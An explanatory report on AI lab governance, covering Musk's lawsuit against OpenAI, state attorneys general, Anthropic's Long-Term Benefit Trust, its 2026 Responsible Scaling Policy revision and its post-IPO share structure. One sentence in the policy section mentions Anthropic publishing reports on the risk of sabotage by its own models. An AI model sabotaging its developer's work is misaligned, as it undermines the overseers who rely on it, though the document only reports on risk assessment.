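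Musk's AI company, xAI, had no outside body of this kind. Musk founded it as a PBC in March 2023, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to Nevada records, xAI had given up that status by May 2024. That was about three months before Musk filed his federal lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public purpose.

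xAI was a Nevada company, so Delaware's 2020 amendments did not govern its exit, but the case shows how quietly a company can leave. The court's order of March 2025 introduced xAI as a PBC without mentioning any change. Two months later OpenAI also called it one in its letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, although its lawyers were fighting Musk in court and had every reason to embarrass him.

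### Charities and attorneys general

A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too many or too vaguely defined to sue. The law relies mainly on the state attorney general to enforce the charity's purpose on the public's behalf. *Injunction malfunction* (Piedmont Exedra, 2025) explains that most states give their attorneys general authority over nonprofits that are incorporated or do business there. OpenAI is chartered in Delaware and headquartered in California, so it had to satisfy both states' attorneys general.

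In California, the attorney general can sue directors who profit improperly from a charity's dealings. The charity, a current member, a current director or an officer may also sue, but only if the attorney general is made a party to the case. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, can grant outsiders relator status, which lets them sue in his place. Musk asked for this status, and Bonta refused in April 2025. His office considered questions about OpenAI's tax exemption a matter for the Internal Revenue Service, which can revoke the exemption but does not run charities.

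Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who works for him, tried to bring a self-dealing claim anyway. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it because neither was still a member or director. The same rule would presumably have kept Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley from bringing such a claim after they left OpenAI's board in 2023, and the directors who remained were much less likely to sue.

The extent of California's authority was uncertain. OpenAI's lawyers reserved their arguments about the scope of Bonta's powers and about the internal affairs doctrine, which leaves relations between a corporation and its directors to the law of the state of incorporation, here Delaware. They also argued that the petitioners were wrong to compare OpenAI with nonprofit hospitals, because California has a specific law on selling hospitals and other health facilities but none on restructuring an AI lab. In January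 2026 Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's internal affairs argument against Musk because OpenAI had built up its assets in California and any breach had allegedly happened there. Her ruling concerned a donor, but the same reasoning would also help an attorney general.

If an attorney general proved that directors had misused charitable assets, a court could order them to return the money, remove them or stop a transaction. Bonta and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, negotiated the restructuring agreements rather than seek such a ruling. Not For Private Gain counts 20 separate concessions in those agreements.

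Bargaining was faster than a contested trial and appeals, and it produced rules for future safety decisions, including some that a judge might never have devised. A court that found a breach would mostly have repaired past damage. But neither official obtained a ruling on whether the nonprofit could lawfully give up its claim to profits above the caps, so the next charity that owns an AI company will have no precedent on that question. Because both officials agreed not to object, they would also now find it harder to challenge the restructuring itself.

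Attorneys general also have limited staff and oversee many charities. The 1964 decision gave trustees standing partly because relying on the attorney general alone had proved impractical. A company with OpenAI's resources can hire as many lawyers as it needs, and an attorney general who sues it and loses may have worked for years with little result.

Politics can affect whether an attorney general sues. One allied with the governor may not want to drive a large employer out of the state, while one running for higher office may like the publicity of a lawsuit. Outsiders cannot force an attorney general to act. Not For Private Gain found gaps in OpenAI's compliance in its September 2026 audit, but could only urge the two attorneys general to watch what the company disclosed.

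### Donors and *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued as a donor. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020 and left its board in 2018. He first sued in state court, then filed a federal case in August 2024. By that November he, Zilis and xAI were making 26 claims against OpenAI, Altman, Greg Brockman, Microsoft and others. The central claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI had breached by building a profit-making business with closed technology.

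Musk first asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to freeze OpenAI's restructuring until the trial, and she refused in March 2025. He had no written gift agreement, only emails, and she called it a "toss-up" whether those had created a trust. But she accepted that using the public's money to turn a charity into a business would cause serious and irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, told Piedmont Exedra that the order was still a win for Musk because the judge saw potential merit in his claim.

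OpenAI argued that donors have no standing to sue. The Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, excluded donors from those who could sue in its second edition but included them in its third. California's courts had also moved toward letting donors sue. One allowed a research and education foundation to sue the UCLA Foundation for failing to fill a professorship that the donor had endowed. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer rule. She also rejected the argument that Musk had lost his rights by giving through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Vanguard and Fidelity that legally own the money and pass it on to charities.

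Donors still have to prove that they gave for a specific purpose. A gift to a hospital for medical research can create a trust, but a gift for a charity's general use does not. Musk said he had attached two terms to his gifts, that OpenAI would share its technology openly and that it would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI denied that he had. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor, had told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor had no more control over such choices than a parent has over a grown child's career. The judge left the dispute over Musk's terms for trial.

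Her ruling also disclosed some of Musk's best evidence. In 2017, while Altman and Brockman were assuring Musk that they supported the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private notes that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". In 2018, before Microsoft invested, its chief technology officer doubted that the big donors had meant to fund a "closed, for profit thing". These remarks suggest that people at both OpenAI and Microsoft understood why donors might object, though they don't prove that a trust existed.

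Just before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims, saying he wanted to focus the case on OpenAI's charitable mission, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026). He still accused OpenAI and its leaders of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of knowingly helping them breach their duties. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that he wanted the defendants to give up as much as $134 billion, and wanted Altman and Brockman removed. He also asked the court to end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

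Jury selection in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was only advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

The time limits ran from when Musk discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrong. For unjust enrichment he had two years, so he needed to show that he could not reasonably have known before August 2022. OpenAI argued that he had known for much longer. He testified that in 2017 he began to suspect he was "being swindled". Altman sent him the terms of the new for-profit business in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019. In 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

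Musk replied that he had learned the true extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. He said OpenAI had not told him that it had moved nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit, or how high the profit cap was. A company witness put the cap at more than $250 billion. In January the judge had thought the evidence could support either side, and the jury believed OpenAI.

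The case therefore settled less than the headlines suggested:

| Question | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did OpenAI and Microsoft organise an investors' boycott of xAI? | The judge refused an injunction in 2025 | Weak evidence; Musk personally lacked standing |
| Did they unlawfully share board members? | The judge dismissed the claim | Standing: both people had left OpenAI's board |
| Did OpenAI's directors enrich themselves through self-dealing? | The judge dismissed the claim | Standing: Musk and Zilis were no longer members |
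| May a donor sue over a charitable trust? | Yes | A ruling on standing |
| Did Musk's gifts create a trust, and did OpenAI break it? | No decision | Timing |
| Did OpenAI and its leaders enrich themselves unjustly at Musk's expense? | No decision | Timing |
| Did Microsoft knowingly help? | No decision | Timing |

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the Daily Journal (*Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*) that there had been "no finding on breach of charitable trust". That is accurate, but no court found a breach either. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle, because timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury. His antitrust claims, which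 concern competition rather than the charity's purpose, may still get a hearing after an order she issued in July, according to Swift and Wilts's *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (2026).

Time limits are a particular problem when a charity changes gradually, as OpenAI did over six years. A donor who objects at the first step may look alarmist and have little damage to show, but by the time the change is obvious, it may be too late to sue. Musk lost because he missed his deadline, but California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, so Attorney General Bonta still had time in 2026 to challenge the 2019 transfers.

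Donors also have their own interests. Musk ran a competitor, and in 2025 he bid for the same assets he said OpenAI had to keep in charitable hands. The judge observed that the bid undermined his claim of irreparable harm. A donor with mixed motives can still be right about the law, and Musk's lawsuit brought out emails, notes and sworn testimony that no regulator had published. But the judge's decision on standing helps very few people. As a trial court ruling, it doesn't bind other judges, and it applies only to those who gave money for a specific purpose. Anthropic has never been a charity, so it has no such donors.

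### Enforcing Anthropic's trust

A purpose trust has no named beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect its purpose, so the trust agreement has to give that right to someone else. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023 that Anthropic itself could enforce its trust, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough of the company's equity for long enough. Under general trust law, a court can order trustees to carry out their duties and can replace those who refuse.

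The threat of a lawsuit against the trustees comes mainly from the commercial side, which is odd for a body meant to be independent of investors. Suppose the trustees put directors on the board who gave in to every demand for faster releases. Anthropic's managers and large shareholders could sue, but they might be the ones who had wanted the faster releases. If the trustees were too strict, the same people would have both the motive and the right to sue, though the trustees would have a good defence if they had followed the trust's purpose.

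### Which enforcers answer to voters

Among the donors, shareholders, directors, trustees and attorneys general who might enforce a lab's public purpose, only the attorneys general are elected by the public. Californians can replace Bonta with someone from another party or someone who promises to be tougher on OpenAI, and Delaware's voters can do the same with Jennings. Federal judges such as Gonzalez Rogers are appointed for life and can decide only the cases that other people bring.

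This gives OpenAI a real, though indirect, connection to the public that Anthropic lacks, but the connection is narrow. Delaware has about a million residents, and few voters there or in California, which has far more, are likely to choose an attorney general for his or her views on AI. People in other states and countries have no vote, although OpenAI's mission covers them too.

No charity controls Anthropic, so attorneys general cannot use charity law to hold it to its purpose. Under section 367, only stockholders can sue over its balancing duty. An attorney general can still act against Anthropic for breaking laws that apply to any AI company, such as California's SB 53.

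## How does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust work, and what has it done?

No charity controls Anthropic, so the company depends on the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep its board committed to a public purpose. The trust can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Between 2023 and late 2026, it filled those four seats, one of the directors it chose left, and all but one of its original trustees were replaced. No public record shows the trust overruling Anthropic's managers. It came closest to being tested in February 2026, when the company withdrew a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

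### A stockholder with no money at stake

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and announced the finished design in September 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* justifies it with the economic idea of an externality, a cost or benefit to people who took no part in a deal. Customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company over the risks it creates for them, but the general public cannot. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status alone gives directors little reason to consider the public, because stockholders still elect them, can sue them, and often pay them in shares. Under the trust, most directors are instead chosen by people who gain nothing when the share price rises.

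The trust works through Class T stock, which carries the right to elect directors but no economic rights. The trustees hold it in a purpose trust under Delaware law. Five trustees vote, and a Delaware institution handles administration. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust's purpose mirrors the company's. The trustees must therefore ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. They have no duty to put safety first, and a trustee who approved a risky but very profitable release could argue that it struck a responsible balance.

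Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected new ones themselves, though they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year so that trustees regularly reconsider whether each colleague should stay. Trustees can also request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though Morley and colleagues note that the company may refuse to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly excessive effort.

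The trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. The company said that a young business works best with few people to satisfy, and that a gradual start would leave room to correct mistakes in an untested design. At the same time, it gave its newer investors their own board seat.

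The trust also receives advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), these include handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. The notice does not give the trustees a veto. If Anthropic planned to transfer its best model to another company, they could not vote on the transfer themselves, but they could ask questions, urge the directors they had elected to vote against it, and replace any who refused.

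The trustees also don't normally decide whether Anthropic releases a model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for managers to defer even to the board on such questions. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the decision. Anthropic said in 2023 that it didn't expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted the trust for extreme events, and gave the example of making sure leaders secured future models against hostile states instead of rushing to be first to market.

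### Who the trustees are

Nine people had served as trustees by late October 2026.

| Trustee | Position when appointed | Joined | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 | Before 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | Before 2026 |
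| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 | January 2026, at the end of her term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | January 2026, at the end of his term |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026, for a job at Anthropic |
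| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

Chris Stubbs filled one of two empty seats on the trust, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). This suggests that the trust had only three of its five members from January to July 2026, and again from August to October. During those months, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and prepared to sell shares to the public.

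Cuéllar's departure raises a harder question about independence. He oversaw the company on the public's behalf for about seven months, then became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees may not own shares in Anthropic, but a trustee who hopes to work there has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Nothing suggests that this influenced Cuéllar's conduct as a trustee. His successors will still have that incentive, and a waiting period between leaving the trust and joining the company would reduce it.

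Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and now helps to oversee Anthropic's main rival. He is the trustee best known for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. None of the four trustees serving in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety. Newer trustees have come mostly from national security, economics and public affairs.

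Anthropic has explained these choices one at a time. It presented Fontaine's appointment as a response to AI's growing effect on national security. Shah said Cuéllar understood geopolitical competition and how governments were adopting AI. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, its president, Daniela Amodei, said his judgement would help it anticipate how advanced AI will affect workers and economies. Stubbs also has links to defence, as a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government.

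There is a good case for such people. Many of the hardest decisions at an AI company concern governments and markets, and Bernanke ran a central bank through a financial crisis while politicians attacked it. Trustees with established reputations elsewhere need little from Anthropic and may have fewer friendships with its staff. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many early employees came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among humanity's most neglected dangers. Robinson went on to run one of that movement's central organisations.

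The trustees are criticized for lacking expertise in AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If managers present test results showing that a model is safe, trustees need to know how the tests could mislead them. Trustees without that knowledge depend on the staff whose work they are checking, as OpenAI's part-time directors do. The trust could use its right to request resources to hire its own experts. Appointing an experienced safety researcher to the empty seat would also answer much of the criticism without removing anyone.

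The trust's design relies heavily on who the trustees are. Frazier called choosing five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission or make people doubt the trust's independence.

### A majority that lasted weeks

The first directors the trust is known to have chosen were Jay Kreps, a software executive, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Shah credited both choices to the trust. It also elected Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By elimination, loops infers that it chose Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Stockholders elected the other three directors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi.

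The trust gained its majority later than planned. TIME reported in May 2024, citing Anthropic's general counsel, that the trust would choose three of five directors by that November. The following year, Anthropic's website still listed only four directors. The trust appears to have reached a majority in the spring of 2026, when its choices held four of the board's seven seats. That missed the November 2024 date but met the 2027 deadline Anthropic had announced.

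Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October, so for more than four months the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but had elected only three of its six sitting members. Stockholders had elected the other three. If the board had split along those lines, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie as chief executive, provided he had no conflict of interest.

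The trustees could have ended this at any time by electing a replacement. They may have had trouble finding a good candidate, or may have had enough confidence in the other directors not to hurry. The second is plausible, because the directors the trust elects are not its delegates and may often agree with management. But Anthropic created the trust for emergencies, and the trust is not well prepared for one if it leaves its board majority unfilled while the company gets ready to go public.

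The directors who remained do hold important positions. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's October filing, says that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee and that Hastings is the lead independent director. It also says that because the trust alone can elect most of the board, stock exchange rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuse it from having an independent nominating and corporate governance committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. She is one of the founders whose influence the trust was meant to limit, and she could not have held the seat without the exemption.

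Outsiders know little about the advice that trustees give. The trustees reportedly supported a limited release of Mythos, a powerful Claude model. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei has since listed the delay among the commercially costly things Anthropic did for safety. The trustees' support may have made the delay easier to defend. But managers wanted it too, so we can infer little from it about the trust's power over them. The same is true of OpenAI's pauses and the Foundation's power over OpenAI's managers.

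### The charge that the trust is powerless

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an AI Lab Watch post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, made the best-known case for doubting that the trust has any real power. It starts from the fact that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published how large that supermajority must be. If a few large investors could reach it, they might never have to use their power, since the trustees might avoid decisions that stockholders disliked for fear of being overruled.

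The post then argues that Anthropic could easily publish the trust agreement, or even just the required percentages, so its refusal suggests that the terms are weak and would embarrass it. The refusal is reasonable grounds for suspicion but not proof. Companies often keep agreements with investors private from habit or on their lawyers' advice, and the terms could have been neither strong nor scandalous. The author does not claim that the trust should have unlimited power, and accepts that someone else might need to step in if it collapsed or acted illegitimately.

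Anthropic had defended the override when it announced the trust, calling the arrangement an experiment and saying it was rare to get something like this right on the first try. Without an override, mistakes in the design could be fixed only if the trustees agreed. The company therefore gave stockholders a "failsafe" but made the required supermajority rise as the trust gained power. This explains why an override exists but does not answer the objection about secrecy, because a rising threshold reassures outsiders only if they know where it starts and ends.

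Some of the post's complaints are now out of date. It pointed out that Anthropic had not said who its trustees were at the time or whether they had elected any directors. Anthropic has since announced new trustees and identified directors whom the trust chose. Some documents were still private in October 2026, when loops listed them. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and the trust had no duty to make public filings about it. A separate voting agreement was also secret, and loops thought it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If so, the trustees could have less freedom than Anthropic's description suggests.

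Even careful observers disagree about what the trust can do because of the secrecy around it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The published accounts of its design mention only notice and the power to elect and remove directors, so the trust would have to block decisions through the board. Anthropic's registration statement later that month revealed much more about the voting rules, including ways for the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. It could give investors little evidence of how the trustees would behave in a dispute with management, because no such dispute had become public.

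### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model became capable of, for example, significantly helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Eleven other AI companies later adopted similar frameworks.

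The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides safety measures into those the company will take regardless of what its competitors do and those it recommends to the whole industry. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally".

| Subject | Earlier policy | Policy of February 2026 |
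| --- | --- | --- |
| A model whose risks are too high | "not to train or deploy" it until safeguards make the risk acceptable | No general promise to pause; delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or to match safer rivals |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at higher levels of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
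| AI that automates AI research | A case that risks are acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, with safety goals and public reporting |
| Reporting | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

The old promise to pause was weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces an escape clause through the policy's earlier versions. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, but required it to press the US government to act in that case. Anthropic could therefore already have cited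 competition as a reason not to pause, but it would have had to invoke an exception and explain its decision.

Under its old policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but reserved the right to weaken them if rivals did not keep up. Under the new one, it promises weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors each develop a model that can automate most AI research, and none of the three can secure its model against a hostile state. Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop unless it used its right to weaken the safeguards. Under the new one, it may continue if it reports the risk and explains why it went ahead.

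### Anthropic's reasons

The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

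Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that they were safe. But passing did not show that the models would help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it could not use such ambiguous evidence to persuade governments or other companies to do the same.

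Some of the later requirements may also have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Meanwhile the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Williams and Freund add a reason set out by Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy. A company that must pause when a model crosses a threshold has an incentive to find that the model hasn't crossed it.

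This last argument deserves some weight because Anthropic was close to such a threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher. If the model had been able to, Anthropic would have had to argue that the resulting risks were acceptable. It admitted that ruling out this ability was becoming "increasingly difficult". The new policy replaced that threshold with one for models that could double the pace of AI progress. A critic can say that Anthropic changed the threshold just before a model reached it. The company can reply that it was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, without waiting for them to reach the threshold.

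Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to support it on balance. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and report more, and they preferred the third option. They also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release dangerously risky models, since breaking a public promise would have drawn far more attention than admitting in a report that the risk is high. They suggested measures Anthropic could have adopted alone without much sacrifice, such as requiring board approval to release models above a certain level of capability.

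### What the trust could do about it

The trust had no veto over the new policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. According to Slashdot's summary of TIME's report, the board approved this change unanimously. Kreps and Hastings were on the board at the time, so at least two directors chosen by the trust voted for it. Anthropic has not published the trustees' advice, and its long explanation of the change does not mention the trustees.

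Beyond giving advice, the trustees could have told Kreps and Hastings that they opposed the change and, as a last resort, removed them. But the trust had not yet appointed a majority of the board, so the other directors could still have approved the policy. The trustees could also have objected publicly, which would have embarrassed a company that presents the trust as evidence of its good intentions. The public record does not show whether they agreed with the decision, objected privately, or thought it was not theirs to make.

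The trustees' silence is especially notable on the security rules, because the change to those rules was very close to the situation that Anthropic had said the trust was for. In 2023 the company gave protection against hostile states as its example of what the trust might insist on despite commercial incentives. In 2026 it replaced its commitment to reach that level of security in future with a recommendation for the industry. The trustees may have concluded that one company could not achieve it, which would be a defensible judgement.

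The new policy did give the trust some authority. Anthropic's reports must now assess the absolute risk of its models, the risk that remains after safeguards. Sometimes the company may instead argue from marginal risk, saying that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk because rivals already sell similar ones. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve it, and they then inform the trust.

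This gives the trustees a formal veto over the argument that Anthropic used to abandon its promise, but the veto has little force in practice. The executives who assess the risk heavily influence whether marginal risk counts as a major reason. The company can release a model between reports, and the February policy doesn't clearly require the trustees to approve the report before the release. The veto also comes from a voluntary policy that the board can amend after consulting the trust. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt any release under an agreement that the company cannot end on its own.

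Anthropic extended the trust's role again on 29 April 2026. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, the trust can now ask for outside experts to review a risk report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. These powers are modest, but they address the trustees' lack of technical expertise better than anything in the 2023 design, because trustees who doubt management's account can now ask for a second opinion without first working out what is wrong with it.

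### Commercial pressure or a change of judgement

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some of them now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless and expected Anthropic to avoid anything that would seriously interfere with its business. Williams and Freund think the company contributed to this loss of trust by letting people believe that its promise to pause was binding.

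The criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to go public in November 2026. According to Nolan, some prominent people in AI safety, a field that had long considered the company an ally, openly broke with it and now see it as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, was among them. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had always sought to start a "race to the top" by showing that a careful developer could succeed commercially, and that it remained true to this vision. In October Dario Amodei had defended the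 new policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety in the previous year, including strict limits on biological uses of Claude and support for California's SB 53.

There is fairly direct evidence that Anthropic dropped the promise because of commercial pressure. The company gave "heightened competition" as a reason in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes. The promise required nothing of Anthropic while the dangerous thresholds were far away, and the company dropped it as they came near. A pause in 2026 would have lost it customers and made its share offering much harder to sell. The new safety goals are not binding, and Anthropic sets them and grades its own progress.

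Anthropic's defenders can point to steps that a company interested only in revenue would probably not have taken. It kept its existing safeguards, some of which lose it business. It began publishing reports in which it may say that its products add to an unacceptable danger, and it gave the trust a right to call in outside reviewers. It could have attracted less criticism by leaving the promise in place and using the escape clause when necessary. Anthropic has also clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, though this is worth much less to outsiders than a promise to pause.

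These readings are hard to separate because Anthropic believes that commercial success serves its mission. Dario Amodei argues that the company's example influences other companies far more when its models are among the best. On that view, losing customers to a less careful rival is bad for humanity as well as for Anthropic, and almost any competitive pressure can give a public-spirited person a reason to go faster. The belief may be correct, but a company that holds it will find it hard to notice when it has started to act for the money, so the trustees' independent opinion would have been valuable in February 2026. Publishing the advice they gave, even years later, would help show whether they tested the company's reasoning or just accepted it.

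## Who can overrule the trust now that Anthropic is publicly traded?

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 left the Long-Term Benefit Trust with the right to elect four of the company's seven directors and gave the founders a majority of the votes on almost everything else. Ordinary shareholders can end the trust, but only with 85% of the vote. The founders and employees can obstruct it more easily, because a board committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats and let employees choose instead. The trust would then choose only three of the seven directors.

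### Five kinds of stock

Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in all. Every one was Class A stock. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
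| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | None |

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to help insulate its founders from outside shareholders by giving them extra votes, which its leaders had never had before. Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

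Before the offering, according to loops, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director of their own, Yasmin Razavi. They gave up that right, and the general vote now fills that seat and the two held by Dario and Daniela Amodei, so the founders can decide all three.

### What the founders' votes decide

The trust's power and the founders' power apply to different decisions. The trust elects its four directors without asking other shareholders. The general vote covers the other three seats and nearly everything else that shareholders decide. Popular AI (2026) warns in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* against adding the two powers together as if they were shares of the same vote. It also points out that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

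Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish its directors' reasons whenever they approve a risky release. Every Class A share votes in favour, but the founders' company votes its Class F share against, and the proposal fails by 49.9% to 50.1%. The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many other shares Anthropic issues. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus states that investors generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

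The founders vote the Class F share as a group, so four of the seven can outvote everyone else. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of Class A votes supported the pension fund's proposal, 60% of the Class F votes would too, and it would pass. A split among the founders would therefore leave the decision to Class A shareholders, including the founders themselves, who each own about 240 million Class A shares.

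Class F disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three were left, two of them could cast 50.1% of the vote. They would not need to own much of Anthropic either. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and keep the same say over the Class F vote.

Dario Amodei has additional votes because two charities that own Anthropic stock have given him irrevocable authority to vote their shares, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

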